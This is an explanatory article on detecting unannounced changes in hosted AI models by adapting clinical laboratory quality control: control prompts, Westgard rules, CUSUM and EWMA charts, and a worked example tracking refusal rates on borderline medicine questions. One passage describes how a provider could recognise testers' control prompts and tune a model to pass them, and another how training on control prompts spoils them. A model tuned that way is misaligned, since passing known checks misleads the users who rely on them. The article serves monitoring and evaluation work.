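# Detecting unannounced changes in hosted AI models with clinical laboratory quality control

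## How hosted models change, and how laboratories check their analysers

A hosted AI model is a model that a company, the provider, runs on its own computers and that customers use over the internet. Customers' programs send text to an endpoint, which is an address where one provider serves one named model, and receive a response. The provider can change the model, or the machinery around it, and keep the name. Customers who build products on endpoints and researchers who publish measurements of them tend to assume that the same name will keep referring to the same thing. A silent change occurs when the provider's change lastingly alters what the endpoint returns and nobody tells the users, whether the cause was an upgrade, a cost-saving measure or a bug.

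Clinical laboratories face a similar problem with their analysers, the machines that measure substances such as cholesterol in patients' blood. An analyser can drift out of adjustment and still produce plausible numbers. Laboratories therefore regularly measure control samples, whose results they already know, and hold back patients' results when the controls come out wrong. A user of a hosted model could do much the same by regularly sending a fixed set of control prompts and comparing the responses with the usual ones on record. How well this works depends first on what can change behind a model name and how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

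### What lies behind a model name

People mostly use "the model" to mean its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Several other parts of the system also affect how a request is answered. The provider usually puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's text, and may add documents from a search. Misuse filters can block the request or the response. Sampling settings control how random the choice of words is. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, have another setting that controls how long they do so. Numerical precision is the number of digits the chips keep in each calculation. Serving software divides the work among chips, and a router decides which machines, and sometimes which model, will handle a request.

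Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, treat all of this as part of the system that a safety evaluation describes. They point out that a provider can change any of it during routine maintenance without changing the model's name. Two customers can also get different configurations on the same day, because providers test changes on some users first and apply different policies in different countries.

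Providers promise to keep only part of a hosted system unchanged. Their firmest promises cover snapshots, which are model names (often containing a date) that the provider promises to keep pointing at the same model. An alias is a name that the provider moves to newer models as they come out. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that a Claude model's weights will stay fixed for the life of its model ID. The promise excludes the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, and Anthropic warns that updates to these occasionally cause "minor differences in observable behavior". Google promises less. Its stable Gemini models "usually don't change", and it gives two weeks' notice by email before moving a "latest" alias. OpenAI moved its chat-latest alias on 6 August and 7 October 2026, according to its *Changelog*.

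Many of these layers have changed in practice. In January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company rewrote the system prompt that gives GPT-5.2 Instant its personality. In February it updated the model itself without renaming it. By then, OpenAI's router was already sending conversations with signs of acute distress to a different model from the one the user had picked. In September the company fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encode images, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

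Users could read about all of these changes. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on an answer at two of its settings in ChatGPT. It also shortened the time at the "Extended" setting by accident, so it could not have announced that change in advance, and it restored the setting 25 days later. A product can also change while the endpoint it uses stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in its programming tool in spring 2026 to changes to the default reasoning effort, the handling of earlier reasoning and the system prompt, none of which affected the programming interface (API).

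OpenAI has offered one way to see configuration changes from outside. Its responses carried a system fingerprint, a short code for the configuration that produced them, and in November 2023 it told developers that it might update that configuration "a few times a year". Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints between 11 March and 10 May 2026 by sending one fixed prompt, from one account, to six OpenAI model names. They found between 37 and 223 distinct codes for each name, including dated snapshots, and the most common code never covered more than 18.8% of a name's responses.

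That is far more often than a few times a year. But a change in the code is weaker evidence about behaviour, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the code stands for, and two codes may belong to servers whose answers no user could tell apart. OpenAI has also marked the field as deprecated, and its newer interface omits it.

### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model produces a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), so in principle the same prompt should give the same response every time.

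In practice it often does not, because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two different orders. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the two sums differ in the last binary digit; in the 32-bit format FP32 they agree. Such differences matter when two tokens have similar probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run of the same question gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The two responses differed from that word on.

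To measure the effect, Yuan and colleagues ran four open models with greedy decoding on twelve hardware set-ups: two types of graphics chip (GPU), two or four chips, and three batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). When one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, ran in BF16, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve set-ups. The length of its responses to a single question had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. In FP32, both standard deviations fell to zero.

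The nine-point figure amounts to about three answers, because that competition has only 30 questions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's figure was 1.04 points. The two models without long reasoning varied by less than two points on every test. All four models are small by commercial standards, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect at a large provider's endpoint.

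Batch size matters most for someone outside, because it changes from minute to minute. The server splits up its sums according to how many requests it is handling, and the split determines the order of addition. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a model completing a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where a different order of arithmetic changes "eggs" to "butter". Thinking Machines Lab, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, calls varying load "the primary reason nearly all LLM inference endpoints are nondeterministic" and rejects the common explanation that results depend on which part of the chip finishes first. If the company is right, one customer's answer depends slightly on how busy all the other customers are, and a control prompt sent at three in the morning may run under slightly different conditions from one sent at noon. *Stochastic CHAOS* describes systems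 that produce bit-for-bit identical outputs using software that keeps the order of addition fixed at any batch size, but the provider decides whether to use such software.

Hardware also contributes to the variation. Anthropic serves Claude on three families of chips, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and says each has "different characteristics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Providers acknowledge that outputs vary. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* offers only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs to customers who fix the seed, the number that starts the random draw. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that responses can still vary when seed and fingerprint both match. Some newer models don't let users even try to make outputs repeatable. For example, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature and does not disclose the probabilities of its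 tokens.

A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed. The user first needs to know how much the answers normally vary, just as a laboratory first establishes how much its analyser's results normally vary.

### A morning in the laboratory

An analyser's results vary even when it measures the same material repeatedly, so a laboratory with a new control material first finds out how much variation is normal. Barry's *The Levey-Jennings Control Chart* gives an example for cholesterol. The laboratory picks two control materials with concentrations near 200 and 240 milligrams per decilitre, the levels at which American guidelines divide patients' results into categories. It measures each material once a day for twenty days. The first has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 4, and the second has a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of 5. These figures are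 the baseline, which describes the control results obtained while the laboratory believes the analyser is working properly.

A technician then draws a Levey-Jennings chart for each control material, with days along the bottom and results up the side. Horizontal lines mark the mean and two and three standard deviations on either side of it. For the first material, the two standard deviation lines fall at 192 and 208, and the three standard deviation lines at 188 and 212. Each morning the technician measures both controls, which together make up one run, and adds a point to each chart before any patient's result goes out.

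On day 1 of Barry's practice data, the controls read 200 and 247, and the laboratory reports its patients' results. On day 5, the first control reads 186. This is below the three-standard-deviation limit of 188, which a sound analyser would very rarely cross, so the laboratory rejects the run and withholds the results. A limit of two standard deviations would catch smaller faults, but the laboratory would then reject about one run in ten when nothing was wrong. Laboratories call this kind of false alarm a false rejection.

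Charting two controls helps the laboratory distinguish systematic from random error. A systematic error pushes results in one direction, as when someone calibrates the analyser against a wrong standard, while a random error widens the scatter. On day 5 the first control was 3.5 standard deviations low while the second, at 254, was slightly high, which looks more like random error. On day 8 both controls were high, at 209 and 264, or 2.25 and 2.8 standard deviations above their means. This suggests a systematic error, although both were back near their means the next morning. Had they stayed high, the laboratory would call this a shift, a lasting change in the mean, and would state its size in baseline standard deviations.

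The distinction also applies to hosted models. New weights that refuse more requests across the board would produce a systematic error. A fault that affects only some requests would also widen the scatter. InfoQ (2025) reported one such fault, a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour.

These checks are all internal quality control, which *Quality control in the Netherlands*, by van Rossum, van Schrojenstein Lantman and colleagues, defines as the frequent analysis of control materials with a predetermined target and standard deviation. Internal quality control shows whether an analyser still behaves as it did, so an analyser that was wrong from the start would pass. Laboratories therefore also join external comparison schemes, in which an organiser sends the same blinded samples to many laboratories and compares their results.

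Controls can also miss errors, particularly when they come from the firm that made the test. MLO's *Developing patient-centric quality control material* (2024) describes a 2015 case in which a manufacturer recalled a hormone test whose results were up to 45% too high. The control in the manufacturer's kit had not shown the error, and as many as 3,500 patients' results were unreliable. The article concludes that an independent control would have caught the error. Its author works for Randox, which sells such controls, so that conclusion deserves some caution, but the recall is reason enough not to rely on the manufacturer's control alone.

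Laboratories also do not follow one agreed procedure. When van Rossum and colleagues surveyed Dutch laboratories in 2023, the 27 that replied differed in their rules, in how they set the standard deviation, and in whether they considered how large an error would harm a patient. However, 24 of them set up quality control for several analysers as if these were a single "virtual analyser". An endpoint with dozens of configurations behind it needs a similar approach. The standard deviation must then be wide enough to cover the differences between machines, which makes a fault in one of them harder to detect.

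### Treating a model as an instrument

In April 2026 the pathologist Caitlin Raymond argued in *Who's Running QC on Artificial Intelligence?* that hospitals manage AI as if it were another module of the electronic patient record (Raymond, 2026). A record system stores information, and its failures are usually visible, such as an empty field or a report that does not print. A clinical AI tool makes a claim about a patient, as a laboratory test does. Raymond would therefore govern AI tools like laboratory tests, with validation before use, controls every morning, limits that trigger action, external comparison, and removal from service when something looks wrong.

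The article is an opinion piece and reports no trial of the idea. The drift that worries Raymond comes mostly from changes in patients, coding habits and clinical routines while the model stays the same. A fixed control prompt would miss this drift because neither the prompt nor the model has changed. Control prompts have a much better chance of detecting changes to the model itself, so the laboratory comparison arguably suits hosted models better than the problem Raymond applied it to.

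Raymond points out a weakness in the comparison. A faulty analyser returns a wrong number, and a doctor can question it, repeat the test or compare it with the patient's condition. An AI system can return a wrong answer that is more persuasive because it is fluent and confident. A second difficulty is that a chart needs numbers, and a response is text. A grader, which can be a person, a program or a second model, has to score each response for the behaviour in question. A grader misled by fluent prose would record a wrong answer on the chart as a good one.

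| In the laboratory | With a hosted model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Analyser | Endpoint | Many machines and configurations can answer under one name |
| Control sample | Control prompt | A grader must turn the response into a number |
| Reagent lot change | Model update | A laboratory can see the lot number; an update may come without notice |

The main mismatch is in the last row. Reagents are the chemicals an analyser uses up, and each lot may behave a little differently. But the laboratory runs its own analyser and normally knows when it opens a new lot, so it can revalidate the test before reporting patients' results. Google gives users nearly the same warning when it emails them two weeks before changing an alias. Users may get no notice of a change in a router or a filter, so they have to use control prompts to find out whether anything changed at all, while a laboratory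 often only needs to check whether a known change did harm.

The user also has fewer remedies than a laboratory, which can recalibrate, replace the reagent or take the analyser out of service until someone finds the cause. A user whose control prompts fail cannot inspect the layers to see which one changed, and can only complain, wait or switch to another model. The provider receives every control prompt, and Ristea and Mavroudis describe how a provider that recognised a tester's prompts could tune a new version to answer them as the old one did. Laboratories do not have to guard against this in their own analysers.

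## What theory and simulation show about multirule procedures

A laboratory that relies on a single control limit gets too many false alarms if the limit is 2 standard deviations (SD), and can miss a modest shift for weeks if it is 3 SD. Multirule procedures are the traditional solution. James Westgard and three co-authors published the best-known one in 1981, and laboratories still call its parts the Westgard rules. As Westgard explains in *"Westgard Rules" and Multirules*, the laboratory chooses several tests that each rarely give a false alarm, and rejects a run that fails any of them.

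### The six rules

A rule's name gives the number of results and the limit they must cross, so 2-2s means two results beyond 2 SD.

| Rule | What the technician looks for | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| 1-2s | One result more than 2 SD from the mean | Nothing yet: a warning to check the other rules |
| 1-3s | One result more than 3 SD from the mean | Random error, or a large shift |
| 2-2s | Two results in a row beyond the same 2 SD limit | Systematic error |
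| R-4s | In one run, one result above +2 SD and another below −2 SD | Random error |
| 4-1s | Four results in a row beyond the same 1 SD limit | Smaller systematic error |
| 10x | Ten results in a row on the same side of the mean | Small systematic error that lasts |

The 1-2s warning suits charts that people keep by hand. In the classic procedure, a technician checks the other rules only after a result falls more than 2 SD from the mean, so ten results in a row on one side of the mean do not trigger a rejection until then. Software can check every rule on every result, and the modern version drops the warning.

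Most of the rules can combine results from different control materials. On day 8 of Barry's cholesterol data, the two controls were 2.25 and 2.8 SD high. That run passes 1-3s but fails 2-2s, so the laboratory rejects it. Several rules can also combine results from different days. According to Westgard, R-4s should not, because a high result on Monday and a low one on Tuesday may come from a change between the two runs rather than wider scatter.

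### False alarms and the power function

If control results follow a normal distribution, 4.55% of good results fall more than 2 SD from the mean, and the chance that at least one of n controls does so is 1 − 0.9545ⁿ. A 2 SD limit therefore falsely flags 8.9% of runs with two controls, 13% with three and 17% with four. Westgard's figures for three and four controls are about one percentage point higher. A 3 SD limit flags 0.27% of good results, or 0.54% of runs with two controls.

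The average run length is the mean number of runs until a rule signals. When every run has the same chance p of an alarm, it equals 1/p. For one control and a 3 SD limit, that is 1/0.0027, or about 370 runs, roughly a year of daily checks. Individual waits vary widely around this average, and the chance of at least one false alarm in the first hundred runs is about 24%.

A rule's power function is its chance of giving an alarm, plotted against the size of the change. For a single control under the 1-3s rule and a shift of d standard deviations, it is

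P(d) = 1 − Φ(3 − d) + Φ(−3 − d),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. At d = 0 the formula gives the false-alarm rate of 0.27%. It rises to 2.3% for a shift of 1 SD, 16% for 2 SD, 50% for 3 SD and 84% for 4 SD. So a chart with 3 SD limits will usually reveal a large fault within a day or two, and is poor at revealing small ones.

### Waiting for a shift of one standard deviation

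Suppose the mean of the control results rises by 1 SD and stays there. In the cholesterol example, the control's average goes from 200 to 204. The upper 3 SD limit is then only 2 SD above the new mean, and the lower limit is 4 SD below it. In *Simulation Study of Average Run Lengths in Statistical Process Control*, Durtka (2018) adds the two tail probabilities, 0.02275 and 0.00003, and gets an average wait of 1/0.0228, or 43.9 results. Half of such shifts would be detected within about 30 results, but one in ten would still be undetected after 100.

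The 2-2s rule is no faster by itself. After the shift, a result lands above the old +2 SD line with probability p = 0.159. Call the average wait M. If the first result is below the line, the wait starts again. If it is above, the second result either completes the pair or sends the count back to the start. Hence

M = 1 + (1 − p)M + p[1 + (1 − p)M],

which simplifies to M = (1 + p)/p², or 46 results. The gain comes from applying both rules together, because some sequences break one rule long before they break the other.

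Walker, Pearson and Schmidt (2020), in *An Analysis of Multirules for Monitoring Assay Quality Control*, measured that gain by simulating a million control results for each size of shift, and published their R code. They report alarms per result, so the inverse of their figures is the average number of results until an alarm. With 1-3s and 2-2s together, a shift of 1 SD takes about 26 results to detect. Adding 4-1s reduces this to about 17, and using all five rejection rules reduces it to about 13.

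But false alarms also become more frequent, from one in 370 results to about one in 160. *Two Alternatives to the Shewhart X Control Chart* (Klein, 2000) makes a fairer comparison by holding the false-alarm rate fixed. It studies a chart that signals only when two results in a row cross the same limit. With the limit at 1.78 SD, the chart gives one false alarm per 370 results, just as 1-3s does, and detects a 1 SD shift in 26 results on average. Looking at two results together therefore speeds up detection without adding false alarms.

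Two other kinds of chart use the whole history of results, and they do much better. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart first converts each result into standard deviations from the baseline mean, y, and then keeps two running totals, one for high results and one for low:

C⁺ₜ = max(0, C⁺ₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k)

C⁻ₜ = max(0, C⁻ₜ₋₁ − yₜ − k)

The chart signals when either total exceeds a limit h. The constant k keeps ordinary noise from accumulating in the totals. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift the user wants to detect. This gives the shortest average delay in detecting that shift of any chart with the same false-alarm rate.

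A worked example comes from Westgard, Groth and colleagues (1977), in *Combined Shewhart-Cusum Control Chart for Improved Quality Control in Clinical Chemistry*. The control has a mean of 100 and an SD of 5, with k = 1 and h = 2.7. Five successive results are 89, 92, 92, 94 and 93. None is anywhere near the 3 SD limit of 85, but the running total for low results climbs from 1.2 to 1.8, 2.4, 2.6 and then 3.0, and the fifth result sets off the alarm. (The 4-1s rule would have caught this particular sequence one result sooner.)

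An EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) chart tracks an average in which older results count for less and less:

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

Here x is the control result, z starts at the baseline mean μ, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest result. The chart signals when z is further from μ than

Lσ√{[λ/(2 − λ)][1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ]},

where σ is the baseline SD and L sets the width of the limits. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* calculates the average waits for both charts. They appear below next to those from Klein and from Walker and colleagues.

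| Chart | Results per false alarm | Results to detect 1 SD | Results to detect 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-3s | 370 | 44 | 6.3 |
| 1-3s, 2-2s | about 280 | 26 | 4.2 |
| 1-3s, 2-2s, 4-1s | about 220 | 17 | 3.5 |
| All five rejection rules | about 160 | 13 | 3.4 |
| Two in a row beyond 1.78 SD | 370 | 26 | 4.6 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.4, L = 2.96 | 370 | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.2, L = 2.94 | 465 | 10.4 | 3.7 |
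| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 465 | 10.4 | 4.0 |

The CUSUM detects a 1 SD shift four times as fast as the 1-3s rule, with fewer false alarms. It is also faster than the full set of Westgard rules, with about a third as many false alarms. It is slightly slower than the 1-3s rule for big shifts (2.6 results against 2.0 for a shift of 3 SD), so people often run a CUSUM and a 3 SD limit side by side. Westgard and colleagues recommended that pairing in 1977. In their simulations, it roughly doubled the chance of detecting a 1 SD shift, with a small increase in false alarms.

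Yet clinical laboratories rarely use either chart, as far as Walker and colleagues know. In 1977 Westgard and colleagues attributed the reluctance partly to the extra work of calculating and maintaining the chart. That was a good reason when technicians plotted points by hand, but it hardly applies to someone who sends control prompts to an endpoint from a script. Such a user has little reason to copy the full set of Westgard rules.

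Because a CUSUM is sensitive to small, lasting shifts, its user may investigate many harmless changes, such as the side effects of routine updates to routers and filters. A lasting shift of half an SD triggers a CUSUM after 38 results on average, compared with 155 for the 1-3s rule.

### Which rules are worth keeping

Walker and colleagues conclude that R-4s and 10x add very little to a rule set's ability to detect shifts in the mean. They are clearly right about R-4s, since adding it raises the alarm rate for a 1 SD shift only from 7.69% to 7.71% of results, while raising the false-alarm rate from 0.55% to 0.63%. This is expected, because a shift pushes results to the same side and R-4s is triggered only by results on opposite sides.

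Their case against 10x is weaker. For a 2 SD shift, adding the rule raises the alarm rate only from 28.9% to 29.1%. But for a 1 SD shift, it raises the rate from 6.0% to 7.7%, which cuts the average wait for an alarm from about 17 results to 13. A laboratory that needs to detect shifts that small would benefit from 10x, though it would benefit more from a CUSUM.

R-4s is there to catch random error, so a test on shifts alone is a little unfair to it. Suppose instead that the scatter doubles and the laboratory measures two controls per run. The 1-3s rule then catches the fault in 25% of runs, and adding R-4s, as Westgard defines it, raises this only to about 27%. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* offers an alternative, which is a separate CUSUM for the scatter. It takes the square root of each result's distance from the mean, in standard deviations, and rescales it:

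v = (√|y| − 0.822)/0.349

With k = 0.25 and h = 6, this chart detects a 50% rise in the SD after about 19 results and gives a false alarm every 251 results. The chapter reports that plotting v on an ordinary chart with fixed limits takes 103 results. The simplest rule, a plain 1-3s chart of the original results, detects the rise almost as quickly as the first chart, after about 22 results, because the rise leaves its limits only 2 of the new SDs from the mean. It also gives false alarms less often, every 370 results.

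In 1993, *Comparison of quality-control rules used in clinical chemistry laboratories* showed that a fundamental formula in another of Westgard's 1977 papers was in error, though the results derived from it were "not seriously wrong". It worked out the properties of the multirule procedure again and found that a well-chosen CUSUM is close to the best option for shifts, drifts, increases in random error and combinations of them. This section's figures for a 1 SD shift follow from the normal distribution, without the faulty formula, and agree closely with the simulation by Walker and colleagues.

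### Choosing a rule for the smallest change that matters

None of this settles how sensitive a chart ought to be. Laboratories start from the allowable total error, which is the largest error in a patient's result that they are prepared to accept. They subtract any known bias and divide by the SD of the method, which gives a figure called sigma. Then

critical shift = (allowable error − bias)/SD − 1.65.

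The 1.65 allows for random error, because 5% of results in a normal distribution lie more than 1.65 SD above the mean. If the mean moves by exactly the critical shift, 5% of patients' results exceed the allowable error. A larger shift would push more results over that limit.

Suppose the laboratory with the cholesterol control has no bias and can accept an error of 16 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Its SD is 4 mg/dL, so sigma is 4 and the critical shift is 2.35 SD, or 9.4 mg/dL. Westgard recommends choosing a rule that has at least a 90% chance of detecting a shift of that size and gives false alarms in no more than 5% of runs, but would accept around a 50% chance of detection for very stable systems.

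*The diagnostic accuracy of quality control rules* (Åsberg and Bolann, 2024) analyzes this four-sigma case with two control measurements in each run. The 1-3s rule detects the critical shift in the first run only 45% of the time. Adding 2-2s raises this to 59%, which is still far too low. Tightening the limit to 2 SD raises detection to 87% but brings the false-alarm rate back to 9%. Averaging the two results and putting a limit on the average works, because random errors partly cancel in an average and the limit can therefore be tighter. With a limit of 1.47 SD, detection is 89% and the false-alarm rate is 3.8%. A limit of 1.44 SD just meets both targets.

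For a more precise method, with a critical shift of about 3.5 SD or more, the 1-3s rule with two controls detects the shift more than 90% of the time without any other rules.

The user of a hosted model would have to set the allowable error, for example by deciding how far an average quality score can fall before customers suffer. Laboratories need to catch a change in the first run because they send out patients' results after every run, but the user of a hosted model may be able to wait longer. If ten days of slightly worse answers would do little damage, a daily CUSUM can look for a much smaller shift than any single-run rule could.

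The critical shift also changes what should count as a false alarm. Walker and colleagues point out that the usual definition covers only alarms raised when nothing has changed, although looking for the cause of a harmless shift wastes just as much time. If a 1 SD shift is harmless, all five rules together will signal it on 7.7% of results, about twelve times the false-alarm rate under the usual definition.

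### When the assumptions fail

All these figures assume that control results are normally distributed and independent of one another, and that the laboratory knows their true mean and SD, but these assumptions rarely hold in practice.

Results that are not normally distributed mainly raise the false-alarm rate. Durtka simulated a chart with a 3 SD limit and an extra rule for two out of three results beyond 2 SD. It gave one false alarm per 225 points with normal data, one per 123 with a heavy-tailed distribution of the same mean and SD, and one per 183 with a skewed distribution. Detecting a 1 SD shift took between 18 and 22 points in every case. With skewed data, a downward shift of 0.2 SD made alarms slightly rarer than no shift at all. Response lengths are likely to be skewed, since a response can run thousands of tokens over the average but cannot have fewer than zero. A yes-or-no score,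 such as whether the model refused, is so far from normal that it needs a different chart.

Results from the same run are not independent when they share an error. Douville, Cembrowski and Strauss (1986), in *The influences of the between- and within-run components of variation*, split the total SD into a part that varies within a run and a part that varies from one run to the next. In most of the chemistry and hormone tests they considered, the between-run part was 0.3 to 3 times the within-run part. At the top of that range, two controls in the same run have a correlation of 0.9, so averaging them cancels very little of the error. The 1.44 SD limit on the average of two controls would then give false alarms in 14% of runs instead of 4%. Control prompts sent to an endpoint in the same minute have the same problem, because they share the same server load and perhaps the same configuration.

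One hospital laboratory's experience suggests that rule violations can be much more frequent in practice than in simulation. *Implementation of new Westgard rules suggested by the Westgard Advisor software* (Cristelli, Occhipinti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the laboratory applied rule sets chosen by a commercial program to five blood tests for two months, with two controls per test each day. At the rates that Walker and colleagues simulated, ten results a day should break one of the five standard rules about once every 16 days. The technicians recorded at least one violation a day, and they found it hard to comply with 10x and its variants because results so often stayed on one side of the mean. Cristelli and colleagues had picked tests that performed poorly, and the laboratory changed reagent lots during the two months, so many of these alarms may have reflected real but small shifts.

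The study concluded that the new rules had not improved analytical performance. Westgard and Bayat (2025), in *Reply to Christelli et al*, objected that this conclusion rests on a misunderstanding of what control rules are for. Sten Westgard's company once sold the algorithms behind the program but no longer earns anything from them. The objection is still fair, since a rule can show that an analyser has drifted but cannot make the analyser more precise, and the study's finding about daily alarms is more useful than its conclusion.

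Finally, the true mean and SD are unknown and have to be estimated. Laboratory guidance cited in Bio-Rad (2005) calls for at least 20 results from 20 separate runs. With only 20 normally distributed results, there is about a 30% chance that the calculated SD is at least 10% too small. If it is 10% too small, the 3 SD limit sits at 2.7 true SDs, and false alarms come every 144 results on average instead of every 370. The calculated mean will typically be off by about a fifth of an SD, and a CUSUM adds up that error day after day as if it were a small real shift.

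Longer baselines and wider limits both help. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with 100 baseline results, in which L for the EWMA chart must rise from 2.94 to 3.38 to give 90% confidence that false alarms will be no more frequent than planned. According to the chapter, this delays the detection of real shifts only slightly. A user of a hosted model could collect 100 responses to a control prompt in a few minutes, but their SD would reflect server load only during those minutes and leave out day-to-day variation, which is why the laboratory guidance calls for separate runs.

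## Making control prompts and charts for a language model

A laboratory usually buys its control material from a manufacturer, but the user of a hosted model has to write their own control prompts. Carelessly written prompts can make a good chart useless. According to MLO, poor control material makes it hard to tell a new error from a fault in the material itself. Laboratories look for material that is stable and homogeneous, comes at several levels, and includes values near the points where doctors change their decisions. It should also be commutable, meaning that it responds to a change in the analyser the way patients' samples do.

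Suppose a company runs a medicines helpline on a hosted model. Some customers' questions, such as how much paracetamol is dangerous for an adult, resemble requests for help with self-harm, and the model refuses some of them. The company wants to know if refusals become more common. It writes 200 such borderline questions and sends each one to the model once a day, and a grader marks every response as a refusal or an answer. During the baseline period, the model refuses 30% of the questions on average.

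### What makes a good control prompt

Control serum has a limited shelf life. Randox's *Acusera 24.7*, a page advertising the company's controls, gives up to four years for freeze-dried material and two years for liquid. A prompt does not decay, but it can stop working as a control if it gets into training data, because a later model may have learned how to handle that question while treating similar questions as before. Publishing a set of control prompts makes this more likely, and a provider that trains on its customers' requests already has the prompts they have sent.

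The company can check whether a model has been trained on its control questions by writing 400 questions, splitting them at random and keeping one half unsent. If an update later changes the refusal rate, the company sends both halves for a week. The average refusal rates for the two halves should rarely differ by more than five percentage points, so a bigger gap would suggest that the model had been trained on the questions sent earlier. This check works only once, because the provider then has both halves.

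Manufacturers also try to make every bottle in a lot alike. Copies of a text are identical, so this is easy to do with prompts, provided that the whole request stays the same, not just the visible question. Many programs add the date, the customer's name or earlier parts of a conversation to the question. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, send fixed prompts many times to estimate how often each answer occurs, and start every request in a fresh session. The helpline company should do the same, and save each complete request with its response.

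The scoring also has to stay the same. In one of Garcia-Lorite and Merino's tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had to classify a borrower who was medium risk under the prompt's rules. With one wording, some responses opened with "High risk" and then corrected it to medium. A grader that reads only the first line would mark those responses wrong, while one that reads to the end would mark every response correct. Either rule would work for a chart, but switching rules or changing the grader would look like a change in the model.

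According to MLO's *Building an effective QC system*, some countries support testing at least two levels of control, usually one normal and one abnormal. Control makers also aim for concentrations near medical decision points, as with Barry's cholesterol controls. On a refusal chart, a prompt's level is the share of the time the model refuses it. Levels near 50% shift most when the model changes slightly.

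To see why, suppose that an update raises the log-odds of refusal, ln[p/(1 − p)], by the same small amount δ for every prompt. A prompt with refusal probability p then moves by about p(1 − p)δ, while a single answer has a standard deviation of √[p(1 − p)]. The size of the change relative to the noise is therefore about

δ√[p(1 − p)],

which is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. So a prompt that the model always refuses is as uninformative about small changes as one that it never refuses. One prompt at 50% is worth nearly three at 10%, or 25 at 1%.

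Existing collections of harmful prompts contain many on which a model's decision rarely changes. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested 876 harmful prompts on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. The model made the same decision all 20 times on 68% of the prompts, and its decisions were substantially unstable on only 14.3%. At that rate the company would have to screen about 1,400 prompts to find 200 useful ones, though a larger share of questions written to be borderline should be useful.

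If the model refuses a prompt five times in ten tries during screening, the true refusal rate may be well above or below 50%. The company should use the screening results only to choose its prompts, then measure the baseline with new runs.

Using only prompts that the model refuses 50% of the time would still be a mistake, because a change can affect some prompts more than others. For example, a new filter that blocked any mention of a medicine would show up most clearly in questions that the model used to answer. So the company chooses 100 questions that the model refuses 10% of the time and 100 that it refuses 50% of the time, for an average refusal rate of 30%.

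The company could also send 20 plainly dangerous requests each day and record the results separately, in case the model completely loses a safeguard. If the model refuses all 20 on each of 28 baseline days, its true rate of answering is probably below about 0.5%. At that rate, it would answer at least one request on roughly one day in ten, but two or more on only about one day in 200. The company could therefore investigate whenever it sees two or more answers in a day.

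Commutability is much harder to achieve. The provider might tune the model on similar test questions, changing its refusals of the control questions without customers noticing any difference. An update might also affect only long conversations, and the company's short questions would not detect it.

Simplifying a control prompt to make grading easier can make its chart a poor guide to the answers users see. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the best music album ever. When they demanded a single title without explanation, the model chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 82% to 90% of responses, depending on the temperature. When they left the question open, it usually ranked that album third or fourth, and *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* came top overall.

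When a provider offers an old and a new snapshot at the same time, the company can test commutability by sending the control questions and a sample of real borderline questions to both. If the refusal rate rises from 30% to 38% on the controls but stays level on the real questions, the controls overstate the change. Passing once is only partial reassurance, because the next update may affect something else.

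Some laboratory materials also have a value assigned through a chain of calibrations. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (Li and Plebani, 2026) points out that even a carefully curated dataset has no such value. Nobody can look up the correct refusal rate for the company's 200 questions. The chart can show that the rate has moved from 30%, but the company has to judge whether the new rate is better or worse.

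### How much the refusal rate varies by chance

If the company drew 200 new questions every day from a large pool, the number of refusals would follow a binomial distribution. The standard deviation of the daily rate would then be

√[p(1 − p)/n] = √(0.3 × 0.7/200) = 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points. But the company sends the same 200 questions every day, so it never happens to draw an unusually easy or difficult set. If the model refuses question i with probability pᵢ, and the answers are independent, the standard deviation is

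√[Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/n.

If the model has a 10% chance of refusing each of 100 questions and a 50% chance of refusing each of another 100, the standard deviation of the daily refusal rate is √(100 × 0.09 + 100 × 0.25)/200, or 2.9 percentage points. The binomial formula, which gives every question the same 30% chance, yields 3.2 points. The gap between the two formulas grows as the questions differ more. If the model always refused 60 of the questions and never refused the other 140, the rate would be exactly 30% every day, but the binomial formula would still give a standard deviation of 3.2 points.

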